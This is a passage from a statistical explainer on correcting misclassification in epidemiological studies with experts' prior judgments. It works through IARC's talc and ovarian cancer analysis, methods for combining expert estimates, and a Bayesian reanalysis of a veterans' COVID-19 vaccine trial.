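IARC used the numbers in two ways. First, it chose six evenly spaced values from each agreed range. Four quantities with six values each give 1,296 combinations, of which 306 satisfy the constraints. For each of the 306, the analysts corrected the counts in all 15 studies and adjusted for other differences between users and non-users. They then combined the studies in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more precise studies more weight. The combined relative risk ranged from 0.81 to 1.30.

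In the second, they used each expert's own estimates and included the uncertainty in them. The table shows these results alongside the difference each expert assumed between cases and controls.

| Error rates from | Cases' sensitivity higher by | Cases' specificity lower by | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (records taken as correct) | 0 points | 0 points | 1.17 (1.10–1.25) |
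| Expert 1 | 6 points | 5 points | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) |
| Expert 2 | 10 points | 0 points | 1.12 (1.00–1.25) |
| Expert 3 | 10 points | 5 points | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |

Expert 2 rated women's recall as the least accurate, yet Expert 2's estimates changed the result least. The difference in accuracy between cases and controls matters most, because an error shared by both groups affects the recorded use of both. IARC's other results show the same pattern. With specificity at 87% for controls and 82.5% for cases, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% in both groups lowered the relative risk only from 1.17 to 1.13. Raising it from 80% to 87.5% in cases alone lowered the relative risk to 1.05.

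Small differences in specificity can greatly change a single study's result. In the Diseases of the Ovary and their Evaluation (DOV) study, only 17.4% of cases and 16.1% of controls reported using powder. Experts 1 and 3 thought that, among people who had never used powder, 15% of cases and 10% of controls would say they had. False reports would then account for nearly all of the cases' recorded use, and the study's odds ratio would fall from 1.09 to about 0.35. With Expert 2's estimates, which give both groups the same specificity, it would be 1.02. The corrected DOV result is so uncertain that it has little influence on the combined result.

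None of this alone decided IARC's verdict. The group rated the evidence from studies of people as "limited", and IARC explains that it could not rule out asbestos contamination of the powders, a problem that correcting for memory errors does not address.

### Error rates that the counts rule out

Some combinations of error rates are incompatible with a particular study's data. As with the clinic's vaccination records, the recorded share must lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity, so a specificity of 80% requires at least 20% recorded use in every group. IARC dropped studies whose data conflicted with the assumed rates, and it lists how many remained in each scenario. At the lowest specificities, 80% for controls and 75% for cases, 14 of the 15 studies remained.

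The printed counts suggest that only 11 should remain. Four studies' controls fall below 20%.

| Study | Controls with recorded use (at least 20% needed) | Cases with recorded use (at least 25% needed) |
|---|---|---|
| DOV | 16.1% | 17.4% |
| Hawaii | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| Cook County, white women | 17.8% | 22.7% |
| Cook County, Black women | 18.8% | 31.8% |

The correction formula gives negative numbers of users for these groups. With sensitivity at 80%, DOV has −217 users among its 1,565 cases and −119 among its 1,841 controls. The two minus signs cancel, so the odds ratio is positive, at about 2.0. The same happens with Hawaii and with the white women in Cook County. Only the Black women in Cook County have a negative count in either cases or controls but not both, which makes the odds ratio negative and obviously impossible.

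A check that removes a study only when its odds ratio is negative would therefore leave 14 studies, and it would reproduce the study counts in all 15 scenarios that IARC reports. IARC does not explain how it screened the studies, so its use of this check is an inference from the arithmetic. The choice of check matters for the largest relative risk in that table, 1.22. A simple meta-analysis of the printed counts gives 1.23 with the three impossible studies included and 1.18 without them. The three expert-specific results avoid this problem because all the experts put specificity high enough.

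Low sensitivity can also conflict with the counts. In the Australian study, 68% of controls reported using powder, more than a sensitivity of 65% allows, and IARC marks the study as incompatible with Expert 2's answers. Even at the top of Expert 2's range, 70%, about 97% of the controls must actually have used powder. Expert 2 is therefore probably wrong about that study, but could still be right about others, where women answered different questions and may have remembered less.

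### What repeated answers can tell

The closest thing to outside evidence comes from the Sister Study, a US cohort of women whose sisters had breast cancer. It asked women at enrolment, and again at follow-up, about their genital talc use in the year before they enrolled. Goodman and colleagues report that 27% said yes at enrolment and 21% at follow-up, and from these answers they estimate a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 95%.

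These two figures describe the whole cohort, almost none of whom had ovarian cancer. Among the 125 women who developed it, reported use rose from 28% to 33%, and the corresponding figures are 83% and 87%. The 83% is based on only about 35 women who had reported use at enrolment, and its 95% confidence interval is 66% to 93%.

The direction of the differences fits IARC's first two constraints, since the women with cancer repeated more of their earlier reports and added more new ones. The third constraint, that sensitivity differs by at most 10 points, looks doubtful because the observed difference is 20 points. With so few cases, though, the true difference could easily be below 10.

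However, agreement between two answers doesn't show that either is accurate. The Sister Study percentages are consistent with one another only if the enrolment answer is treated as the truth. On that assumption, the whole cohort's sensitivity is about 63%, which would support Expert 3. If the follow-up answer is treated as the truth, it is about 82%, which would support Expert 2. A woman who wrongly denied using powder both times would count as correct either way. The question also covered a single year, while most case–control studies ask about lifetime use.

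Goodman and colleagues applied the Sister Study figures to the New England data. With 83% and 87% for cases and 63% and 95% for controls, the odds ratio fell from 1.30 to 0.62, which would make talc protective. They do not believe it is, and think the result shows how strongly recall can distort such studies. It could equally mean that the assumed gap between cases and controls is too large. All four worked for Gradient, a consulting firm that has done litigation work on talc, and two industry associations funded some of the initial research.

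The Sister Study's own bias analysis, *Intimate Care Products and Incidence of Hormone-Related Cancers* (2024), reached a different result with data from the same women. After one correction for reporting errors, the hazard ratio, a relative risk that accounts for time, was still 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.89). Analysts using the same data can therefore disagree about recall almost as much as experts working without data.

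### An average that two experts rejected

Wu, Burstyn and colleagues (2026) reused the IARC experts' answers in a Bayesian analysis of pooled case–control data, published in *BMC Medical Research Methodology* as *Recall bias in population-based case-control studies of ovarian cancer*. HESI's announcement of a webinar by Burstyn with the same title gives an odds ratio of 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.4) before adjustment and 1.08 (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.77) after.

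The code in *Appendix 1* averages the three experts' answers before it fits a Beta distribution. For controls' sensitivity the calculation is:

- best guess: (90 + 65 + 80) ÷ 3 = 78.3%
- lower limit: (85 + 60 + 75) ÷ 3 = 73.3%
- upper limit: (95 + 70 + 85) ÷ 3 = 83.3%

The averaged range, 73% to 83%, excludes every value that either expert thought likely, and the fitted curve puts well under 1% of its probability in the two experts' ranges combined. The averaged range is as narrow as each expert's own, although their best guesses are 25 points apart. Averaging the limits would give a ten-point range however far apart the experts were. The fitted curve carries as much weight as checking about 300 women.

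A mixture keeps the disagreement by giving each expert's curve a weight, here one third, and adding the weighted curves. For sensitivity among controls, this produces three separate humps, centred on 65%, 80% and 90%. The 95% range runs from about 61% to 94%, and the standard deviation is about four times that of the averaged prior.

The mixture has to keep each expert's answers together. Expert 1 gave high sensitivities for both cases and controls, and Expert 2 gave low ones for both. If the analysis draws each rate from a separate mixture, it will sometimes pair Expert 1's 96% for cases with Expert 2's 65% for controls. None of the experts proposed a gap of 31 points, and it violates their constraints.

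Adding up the 11 case–control studies in IARC's table gives a crude odds ratio of 1.30. Correcting it with each expert's full set of best guesses gives 1.04, 1.16 and 0.96. Combining one expert's answers for cases with another's for controls gives a much wider range, from 0.61 to 1.98. The analyst should therefore draw an expert first and then take all the error rates from that person.

Wu and colleagues' credible interval is wide despite their narrow priors, partly because the result is very sensitive to specificity. All three experts put the specificity among controls at 85% to 95%. In the summed counts, with the other rates held at the experts' averages, moving this specificity across that range changes the odds ratio from 1.42 to 0.85. The experts' agreement does not mean the specificity is well known, and all three could be wrong in the same direction.

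The paper concludes that reporting bias "likely accounts for" the statistically significant results of individual studies, but the analysis does not establish this. Its interval includes the unadjusted estimate of 1.3 as well as 1, and the lower estimate follows from priors that already assumed cases over-report. The posterior average sensitivities and specificities, 87% and 86% for cases and 78% and 90% for controls, are within about a point of the prior averages. Burstyn's webinar abstract makes the more defensible claim that the association is much less certain than unadjusted analyses imply.

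### Five ways to combine experts

The choice of method can matter more than any single expert's answer. The table applies several methods to the same three answers about controls' sensitivity.

| Method | 95% range or agreed limits |
|---|---|
| Discussion, as in IARC's agreed range | 80–95% |
| Average of the experts' limits | 73–83% |
| Equal-weight mixture of the three curves | 61–94% |
| Three answers treated as independent measurements | 75–81% |
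| Simple hierarchical model based on the three best guesses | 47–100% |
| Separate results | 85–95%, 60–70% and 75–85% |

Discussion to consensus works best when the disagreement comes from a misunderstanding, such as when two coordinators count different groups of patients or only one knows about a broken registry link. It is less useful when people have the same evidence but judge it differently, because the agreed range may reflect who spoke first or most confidently. In SHELF, experts try to agree on what an impartial listener would believe after hearing the discussion, which is meant to reduce this risk. The analyst should still keep the private answers, because without them nobody could see that IARC's range excluded Expert 2's.

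Equal weights need no information about which experts are better. The mixture of their distributions is wide when they disagree, which is usually right if the analyst can't tell who is wrong. But one careless expert among three gets a third of the probability.

**Weights from test questions** are the basis of Cooke's classical method, which uses about ten questions with known answers. The analyst compares the shares *s* of true values that fall in the four intervals between an expert's percentiles with the expected shares *p* (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) by calculating

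2 × number of questions × sum of [*s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)]

and converts the result into the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose that, out of ten true values, one falls below an expert's 5th percentile, four and five fall in the two middle intervals, and none falls above the 95th. The statistic is 1.5 and the probability 0.68. If another expert's true values fall three, two, two and three, the statistic is 15 and the probability 0.002. The first expert scores more than 300 times as high as the second.

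The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the person's ranges are, so that nobody can do well by answering "0% to 100%" every time. Anyone below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. A panel on talc could have used test questions about other exposures, such as folic acid and mobile phone use, since Goodman and colleagues cite checks of how well people recall them. For clinic staff, more practice questions like the one about Ontario's billing records would be enough.

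**Hierarchical models** treat each expert's answer as an imperfect measurement of the true value and estimate how much the answers vary. Three experts provide very little data for estimating that variation. The best guesses of 90%, 65% and 80% have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and the usual 95% interval for their underlying average runs from 47% to beyond 100%. The analyst has to add a prior for how much experts vary, which largely determines the answer. The model can also give too narrow an interval if it ignores shared errors, since experts who have read the same studies are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, treating the three answers as independent measurements gives an interval of 75% to 81%, which is narrower than any expert's own range. Perälä and colleagues' model of fisheries experts worked better because it could draw on their earlier estimates.

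Reporting a separate result for each expert avoids the problem of combining their answers and shows whether the disagreement matters. In the talc case it matters less than the answers suggest, because all three experts' numbers reduce the relative risk to between 1.04 and 1.12, and none of the intervals clearly excludes 1. In the POPPI trial, the conclusion depended on whether one believed the most sceptical or the most enthusiastic person, which a single pooled figure would have hidden. With 30 respondents, the analyst can show the pooled result alongside the most extreme individual ones.

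### Which method predicts best

The best evidence comes from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's 2020 analysis of a collection of studies with known answers, which compared ways of combining a panel's answers into one prediction. Taking the median of an equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions improved predictions by 46% over a simple average of their medians. Weighting the distributions by the experts' performance on test questions improved predictions by 65% over the same average.

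Most of the gain therefore came from combining distributions instead of averaging numbers, and combining distributions requires no test questions. This supports the mixture over the averaging in Wu and colleagues' reanalysis, although the comparison covered medians, not ranges.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether high scores were due to luck. They shuffled experts at random between panels and found that chance could not produce score differences as large as those in the real panels. Some experts consistently perform better than others, so it makes sense to give their judgments more weight.

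Cooke was testing a method he had developed himself, and its advantage in estimating error rates depends on test questions that resemble the real one. Someone who is good at estimating how well people remember taking vitamins may be no better than anyone else at estimating how many flu shots a clinic's records miss. Without at least ten relevant questions, an equal-weight mixture that keeps each expert's answers together is safer, with each expert's results reported separately beside it.

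## How are the observed counts corrected, and what did that change in a real trial?

Once a team has priors for each site's error rates, it can use them to correct the study's data. Kaplan and colleagues developed a method for trials that randomise whole clinics or health systems instead of individual patients. It changes only two numbers per clinic, the count of eligible patients and the count of those patients who were vaccinated during the study.

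### Correcting one clinic's counts

Take the clinic that lists 300 of its 1,000 patients as vaccinated and 700 as unvaccinated. Suppose 4% of the 700 and 4% of the 300 had already had the vaccine before the study began, so should have been excluded. Suppose also that 10% of the eligible patients with no recorded dose were vaccinated elsewhere during the study. Kaplan and colleagues apply these three rates in a fixed order.

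| Step | Calculation | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly eligible, no recorded dose | 4% of 700 | 28 |
| Wrongly eligible, recorded dose | 4% of 300 | 12 |
| Eligible patients | 1,000 − 28 − 12 | 960 |
| Eligible, recorded dose | 300 − 12 | 288 |
| Eligible, no recorded dose | 960 − 288 | 672 |
| Hidden vaccinations | 10% of 672, rounded up | 68 |
| Corrected vaccinations | 288 + 68 | 356 |

Uptake rises from 30% to 37% (356 of 960). The whole increase comes from the hidden vaccinations, because removing 4% of both groups leaves uptake at 30%.

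The order matters because it determines which patients the 10% refers to. The 28 wrongly eligible patients were vaccinated before the study, so the analyst must remove them before estimating hidden vaccinations during it. Taking 10% of all 700 counts some of the 28 twice. Here the mistake adds only two people, but it grows with the number of wrongly eligible patients. If 20% of the 700 and none of the 300 had been vaccinated before the study, the correct order would give an uptake of 41.4%, while taking 10% of the original 700 would give 43.0%. Staff therefore need to know that the question about hidden vaccinations covers only eligible patients.

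The method rounds every correction up to a whole patient. At a clinic with only 15 unvaccinated patients, a 7% misclassification rate would reclassify two of them, or 13%. This can't have mattered much in the veterans' trial, where clinics averaged more than 3,300 patients.

The calculation also ignores chance variation in the number of hidden vaccinations. If 7% of patients at clinics like this one have a hidden vaccination on average, the number among 700 patients could easily be anywhere from 36 to 62, but the method always adds 49 when it draws a rate of 7%. Across a hundred clinics, most of these chance differences cancel out.

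The method does not identify which patients had a hidden vaccination. An alternative by Massimiliano Russo and Luca Greco does, by reversing a patient's recorded status when it strongly contradicts what the patient's characteristics predict. In the experience of Kaplan and colleagues, its accuracy depends on how common vaccination is and how well the characteristics predict it. Working with clinic totals avoids this problem but loses detail, because the model uses only the proportion of women at each clinic, not the sex of each patient.

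### From corrected counts to an odds ratio

The corrected counts go into a logistic regression, which models the odds of vaccination at each clinic based on whether its staff received the training and on characteristics such as its patients' sex. The model also includes a separate adjustment for each clinic and each health system, because patients in the same place tend to be similar.

Kaplan and colleagues estimate the model with a Gibbs sampler, a program that cycles through the unknown quantities and draws a random value for each, given the current values of the others. After many passes, the values it has drawn approximate the posterior. In their version, each pass does the following:

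1. It draws new error rates for every clinic from the priors.
2. It uses them to correct the clinic's number of eligible patients and number of vaccinations.
3. It draws new values for the regression's effects, given the corrected counts.
4. It draws new values for how much clinics and health systems differ from one another.

Step 3 is difficult in a logistic regression, so the sampler uses a technique from Nicholas Polson, James Scott and Jesse Windle. It draws an extra random number for each clinic from a Pólya–Gamma distribution, and can then draw the effects from a normal distribution.

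Each pass produces one odds ratio for the training. The middle 95% of these odds ratios form the credible interval, and the share above 1 is the probability that the training increased vaccination. In their simulations, the researchers discarded the first 500 passes, because the sampler might not have settled by then, and kept the next 2,000.

The sampler draws the error rates afresh from the prior on every pass and never uses the study's data to update them. A full Bayesian analysis would favour rates that make the observed counts more plausible. Drawing only from the prior may lose useful information, but it makes the result easy to interpret, because the result reflects exactly the error rates that the team assumed.

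Statisticians call this kind of analysis cutting feedback. In *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior*, Hutchings, Rumsey and colleagues (2024) warn that in such analyses, redrawing quantities like the misclassification rates at every pass often leads to the wrong distribution. The regression's current values still partly reflect the previous rates, and one pass may not be enough for them to adjust.

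The safer method is to draw one set of rates for all clinics, hold it fixed until the regression has converged, keep one or more odds ratios, and repeat with a new set. Hutchings and colleagues call this the gold standard, although it takes more computing time. With only about a hundred clinics in the regression, the extra time would probably be manageable for a trial team. The shortcut probably did little harm in the veterans' trial, because the priors were so narrow that the corrected counts hardly changed between passes, but it would be riskier with wide priors.

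### Why the gap between the arms matters most

A short formula shows what the correction does to an odds ratio. Suppose a clinic has Y recorded vaccinations and U patients without one, and that a share ρ of the U patients were in truth vaccinated. The corrected number of vaccinated patients is Y + ρU, and (1 − ρ)U remain unvaccinated. Dividing the first by the second, and then dividing top and bottom by U, gives

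corrected odds = (observed odds + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

In their simulations, Kaplan and colleagues use a recorded uptake of 33% in the training arm and 30% under usual care. These give odds of 0.493 and 0.429, for an odds ratio of 1.15. The table shows the formula's results for different hidden-positive rates.

| Hidden in training arm | Hidden in usual-care arm | Corrected odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 |
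| 7% | 7% | 1.13 |
| 17% | 17% | 1.11 |
| 13% | 7% | 1.33 |
| 17% | 7% | 1.49 |
| 7% | 11% | 1.00 |

When the misclassification rate is the same in both arms, the odds ratio barely changes, even if that rate is 17%. A difference between the arms matters far more, because each percentage point added to one arm's rate changes the odds ratio by about 3%. A difference of four points in the wrong direction makes the apparent benefit disappear. A trial team that can't say how complete its records are may still be able to judge whether they are equally complete in both arms, which is more useful to know.

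Patients wrongly counted as eligible matter less. Removing them multiplies the observed odds by (1 − rate among the vaccinated) ÷ (1 − rate among the unvaccinated), which is 1 when the two rates are equal. Rates of 4% among the vaccinated and 10% among the unvaccinated would raise the odds by about 7%, but if this happened in both arms, most of the effect would cancel out of the odds ratio. The main effect is a loss of precision. Kaplan and colleagues show that when the two rates are equal, the information expected from a clinic falls in proportion to the patients removed.

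### The veterans' trial

The trial tested motivational interviewing, a way of talking with patients that helps them find their own reasons to change instead of telling them what to do. Five Veterans Health Administration systems trained staff to use it when discussing COVID-19 vaccines, and five continued their usual vaccine promotion. Seal and colleagues report that 1,575 providers and other staff attended 45 virtual sessions.

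Over the following year, 38.9% of patients in the training arm and 34.4% under usual care had at least one COVID-19 dose recorded. The raw odds ratio was 1.21, which fell to 1.16 after adjustment for each patient's age, race, earlier primary care visits and other characteristics. Kaplan and colleagues' clinic-level model, which used averages of such characteristics, gave an odds ratio of 1.08 before any correction for misclassification.

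Because the trial counted any dose, the correction needed only the hidden-positive rate. Seal and colleagues chose this outcome partly because the records could not reliably separate first doses from boosters, especially when patients got them elsewhere. Since 78% of the patients had completed their first series before the trial, most of the doses that could count were boosters. According to *Rates of and Factors Associated With Primary and Booster COVID-19 Vaccine Receipt*, adding Medicare claims to veterans' records raised measured uptake only slightly, but the records probably miss more boosters than first doses because vaccines became easier to get in the community over time.

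For each health system, the team started from the vaccinations that state registries confirmed, which set a lower limit, and added the assumed fraction, r, of the patients with no registry record:

most likely rate = share confirmed by the registry + r × share with no registry record

The team tried r values of 25%, 50% and 66%. All figures in the table are percentages of the patients recorded as unvaccinated, and the averages weight every system equally.

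| Health system | Confirmed by registry | No registry record | Rate if r = 25% | Rate if r = 50% | Rate if r = 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care 1 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 14.0 |
| Usual care 2 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Usual care 3 | 3.9 | 30.7 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| Usual care 4 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 14.9 |
| Usual care 5 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| **Usual-care average** | 5.0 | 16.3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
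| Training 6 | 6.4 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| Training 7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Training 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| Training 9 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Training 10 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| **Training average** | 6.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.1 |

(For system 2, Kaplan and colleagues print 13.5% at r = 50%, but their formula gives 13.2%, the same as for system 9. The two systems have identical inputs, presumably because they are the two to which the team gave the other systems' averages.)

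The two arms can have different error rates even when r is the same for both. Registries confirmed more hidden vaccinations in the training arm, but the usual-care arm had more patients with no registry record, largely because of system 3. The average hidden-positive rate is therefore higher in the training arm when r is below about 30%, and higher in the usual-care arm when r is above that. Choosing the same r for both arms in order to assume equal errors thus changes the gap between the arms.

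### Nine scenarios

The team ran the model for all nine combinations of r values in the usual-care and training arms.

| r, usual care | r, training | Odds ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that the odds ratio is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1.072 | 0.665–1.609 | 60% |
| 25% | 50% | 1.155 | 0.734–1.709 | 74% |
| 25% | 66% | 1.209 | 0.773–1.786 | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.947 | 0.581–1.449 | 35% |
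| 50% | 50% | 1.017 | 0.638–1.523 | 49% |
| 50% | 66% | 1.069 | 0.675–1.583 | 60% |
| 66% | 25% | 0.875 | 0.534–1.354 | 22% |
| 66% | 50% | 0.943 | 0.583–1.447 | 34% |
| 66% | 66% | 0.987 | 0.625–1.485 | 42% |

The corrected odds ratio ranges from 0.875 to 1.209 across the scenarios, compared with 1.082 without correction. Every interval includes 1, and the most favourable scenario gives an 81% probability that the training helped, below the 95% that the researchers treat as noteworthy.

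The corrected-odds formula reproduces most of these results with simple arithmetic. Using 34.4% uptake under usual care, odds 1.082 times as high in the training arm, and the average rates in the table of health systems, it gives odds ratios of 1.08, 1.22 and 0.90 for the first, third and seventh rows. In all nine scenarios, its odds ratio is within 0.03 of the full model's. A team can therefore see roughly how much its priors will matter before writing a sampler.

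Seal and colleagues report that allowing for misclassification "did not alter the results". The main conclusion did stay the same, since none of the analyses found a clear difference between the arms. But the best estimate moved from a modest benefit to a modest harm, depending on what the team assumed about patients with no registry record. The conclusion stayed the same mostly because the trial was too imprecise to detect an effect of either size.

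The results also depend on the starting odds ratio. Applying the same formula to the patient-level odds ratio of 1.16 instead of 1.082 gives values from about 0.95 to 1.29 across the scenarios. The patient-level analysis had a narrower interval, 0.89 to 1.50, so the interval in the most favourable scenario would come close to excluding 1.

### A narrow prior around an uncertain guess

Within each scenario, the priors extended only about one percentage point either side of the most likely rate. Even if every clinic in an arm were off by a full point in the same direction, the odds ratio would change by less than 3%. The sampler draws a separate rate for each clinic, so most of these deviations cancel out and the effect is smaller, unless errors at different sites are correlated. By contrast, raising r from 25% to 66% in the usual-care arm alone lowers the odds ratio from 1.072 to 0.875, or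 by 18%.

The uncertainty that matters is about r. It is represented only by three scenarios, with no indication of how plausible each one is, so none of the credible intervals includes this uncertainty.

The priors on the error rates are too narrow to explain the wide credible intervals, so the width doesn't reflect a generous allowance for errors in the records. On the log scale, the interval in the first scenario is about 70% wider than the interval from the trial's patient-level analysis. The difference more likely comes from how the model treats variation between only ten health systems, and from its use of clinic totals. Kaplan and colleagues could have settled this by running the same Bayesian model with all error rates set to zero, but they compare their results only with a standard regression.

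A prior for r would include the uncertainty about r in the interval. By a rough calculation, if the team had drawn r separately for each arm from the distribution fitted to the nurse's range of 10% to 45%, the clinic-level interval would have been about 5% wider and the narrower patient-level interval about 14% wider. One result would have replaced the nine, and readers could have seen how much of the uncertainty came from the records.

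The team's values for r are also open to question. The team does not report what share of the "unvaccinated" patients with a registry record had in fact been vaccinated, but it was between 3.5% and 8.3% in each system. If patients with no record had been vaccinated equally often, r would be about 7%, far below the lowest value the team tried. The formula then gives an odds ratio of about 1.10, slightly higher than with no correction.

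Some patients have no record because they were vaccinated somewhere that does not report to the registry, so the true r could be higher than 7%. Others have no record because they never had a COVID-19 vaccine, so it could also be lower. The 44% that McGreevy and colleagues found among patients of unknown status doesn't resolve this, since the registries had records of those vaccinations. But scenarios that start at 25% leave out a plausible part of the range.

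The trial team rejected r = 66% on the grounds that people who seldom use the veterans' health system are less likely to be vaccinated, a reason it gives only after the odds ratios. The trial's data seem to support this. Seal and colleagues found that the odds of a recorded dose were 1.74 times as high among patients with three or more primary care visits in the previous year as among those with at most one. However, patients who rarely visit are also more likely to get their shots elsewhere, and the records may miss those doses. Part of the difference could therefore come from the errors the analysis is trying to correct.

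Dropping the 66% scenarios removed both the highest and the lowest odds ratios, so it did not shift the result towards either arm. Kaplan and colleagues give the remaining range as 0.943 to 1.155, but 0.943 comes from a scenario with r at 66% under usual care. Without any 66% scenarios, the range starts at 0.947.

### Does the method work when the truth is known?

Kaplan and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 90 clinics in ten health systems. Recorded vaccine uptake was always 33% in the training arm and 30% under usual care. In all three scenarios, 7% of people recorded as unvaccinated in the usual-care arm had actually been vaccinated. In the training arm, that share was 7%, 13% or 17%, so the true odds ratios were about 1.13, 1.33 and 1.49.

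For each version, the researchers tried 18 sets of priors. Nine assumed the same error rates in both arms, and the other nine assumed different hidden-positive rates, with the higher rate in the training arm in all but one case. They ran 100 simulated trials for each setting and recorded how far the estimated effect was from the truth and how often the 95% interval contained it.

The main finding is that the priors need to get the difference in misclassification rates between the arms about right, but not the rates themselves. When the true rates were 13% and 7%, three sets of priors gave nearly unbiased estimates, although only one of them had the correct rates.

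| Assumed rate, training arm | Assumed rate, usual care | Gap | Corrected odds ratio (truth: 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4% | 5 points | 1.31 |
| 13% | 7% | 6 points | 1.33 |
| 17% | 10% | 7 points | 1.36 |
| 9% | 10% | −1 point | 1.09 |
| 17% | 4% | 13 points | 1.64 |

In this version, priors that assumed equal misclassification rates in both arms underestimated the effect, and their intervals often missed it. When the true rates were 17% and 7%, these priors did about as badly as a standard regression that ignored misclassification. When the true rates were equal, the standard regression was also nearly unbiased, as expected from the formula, but its intervals contained the true effect less often than the Bayesian model's.

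That last advantage probably has little to do with correcting the records. Even when the researchers gave the standard regression the corrected counts, which a real study would never have, its intervals contained the truth less often than those of the better Bayesian settings. This fits the explanation that the Bayesian model's intervals are wider because of how it handles a small number of health systems.

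The simulations ran only 100 trials per setting, so an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time could easily appear to do so 91% or 99% of the time. Small differences between settings therefore mean little. Every prior for the hidden-positive rate was as narrow as in the real analysis, extending no more than two percentage points either side of its peak, so the simulations don't show how the method behaves with the wide ranges that clinic staff would honestly give.

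The researchers also never simulated a trial in which more vaccinations were missed in the usual-care arm than in the training arm. The real trial's registry figures imply this pattern whenever r is the same in both arms and above about 30%. The formula suggests that the method would work as well here as in the simulated cases if the priors got the difference between arms right, and would be just as wrong if they didn't.

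## How far do the error rates of different sites move together?

Separate priors for ten sites describe the uncertainty about each site's error rate, but not whether a higher-than-expected rate at one site makes higher rates at the others more likely. Drawing each site's rate independently implies that it doesn't. Overestimates at some sites then offset underestimates at others, so the uncertainty about the average shrinks as the number of sites grows, even if nobody has learned anything new.

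### What independence does to the numbers

Suppose staff are unsure of the hidden-positive rate at each of ten sites, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The correlation between their errors at different sites can be anything from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (moving as one). For n sites, the standard deviation of the average rate is

site standard deviation × √((1 + (n − 1) × correlation) ÷ n)

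If each site's error rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average across ten sites has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points when the sites are independent, 2.2 when their correlation is 0.5, and 3 when it is 1. With a hundred independent sites it would fall to 0.3 points, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would never fall below 2.1, however many sites were added.

A trial's result depends more on the difference in error rates between its two arms than on the average error rate. The table splits the ten sites into two arms of five.

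| How the doubts are related | Standard deviation of the ten-site average | Standard deviation of the gap between arms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.95 points | 1.9 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 among all ten sites | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 within each arm, none between arms | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| All ten move as one | 3.0 points | 0 |

An error that raises all ten rates equally doesn't change the difference between the arms. An error common to one arm does, and adding more sites to that arm doesn't reduce it. In the veterans' trial, each point of difference between the arms changed the odds ratio by about 3%. At that rate, the 95% range for the odds ratio from this source alone would be about 11% either way in the first row, 8% in the second and 19% in the third. Assuming independence can therefore make a result look too certain if sites share errors within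 one arm, or too uncertain if they share them across both.

Kaplan and colleagues describe their priors as giving all the sites in an arm the same three error rates, but their sampling steps draw separate rates for each site. Their priors are so narrow that the choice hardly matters. With a wider prior, such as one with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and 45 clinics in each arm, the gap between the arms' average error rates would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points if each site had its own draw, and 4.2 points if each arm shared one. The odds ratio would be uncertain by about 4% either way with separate draws and by about a quarter with shared draws.

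### What sites have in common

Uncertainty about two sites' error rates can be correlated even when the rates are quite different. Suppose the best guesses are 5% at one clinic and 12% at another, and both clinics rely on the same state registry. If the registry misses more doses than expected, both guesses are too low.

Registry law is one such common cause. *Comparison of immunization information systems, electronic medical records, and self-report* (Vanasse, Safdar and colleagues, 2025) covers vaccination against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a cause of lung infections, among patients aged 60 and over at 26 hospitals in 20 states. State registries held 92% of the vaccinations where the law requires providers to include them, and 65% where patients must consent. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the registries, along with hospital records and patients'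 answers, to decide who had been vaccinated. If a trial's sites in consent states were all in one arm, a wrong guess about those registries would affect only that arm, as in the third row of the table.

The sites are also linked if one coordinator estimates the rates at all ten, because any optimism that person has about records in general affects every estimate. The intervention can link the sites within an arm too. Trained staff may ask more patients about shots they had elsewhere and enter them in the record, which would lower the hidden-positive rate at every trained clinic by an unknown amount.

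### Asking about the links

Ten sites have 45 pairs, and 90 clinics have about 4,000, so nobody can state a correlation for each pair. A hierarchical prior avoids this by splitting each site's rate into parts:

site's rate = typical rate + arm's deviation + site's own deviation

The sampler draws one typical rate for the whole study, one deviation for each arm and one deviation for each site. Analysts usually add these on the log-odds scale, which keeps every rate between 0 and 100%.

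Answers to the two questions suggested earlier for studies with many sites supply two of the parts. Suppose a coordinator is 90% sure that the typical rate is between 3.5% and 10.5%, and thinks that the second and nineteenth of 20 sites ranked by rate would be 6 points apart. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the typical rate and the site deviations each have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Together, they give each site's rate a standard deviation of 3 points and the rates at any two sites a correlation of 0.5, as in the second row of the table.

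A separate question should ask directly about the gap between the training and usual-care arms: "Of every 100 patients with no recorded dose, how many more or fewer at the trained clinics than at the others had the vaccine elsewhere?" Staff may be able to answer this even if they have little idea of the overall rate. The talc experts made a similar judgment when they limited how far cases and controls could differ in accuracy. The training arm's rate is the usual-care rate plus the gap, so the analyst needs a prior for each.

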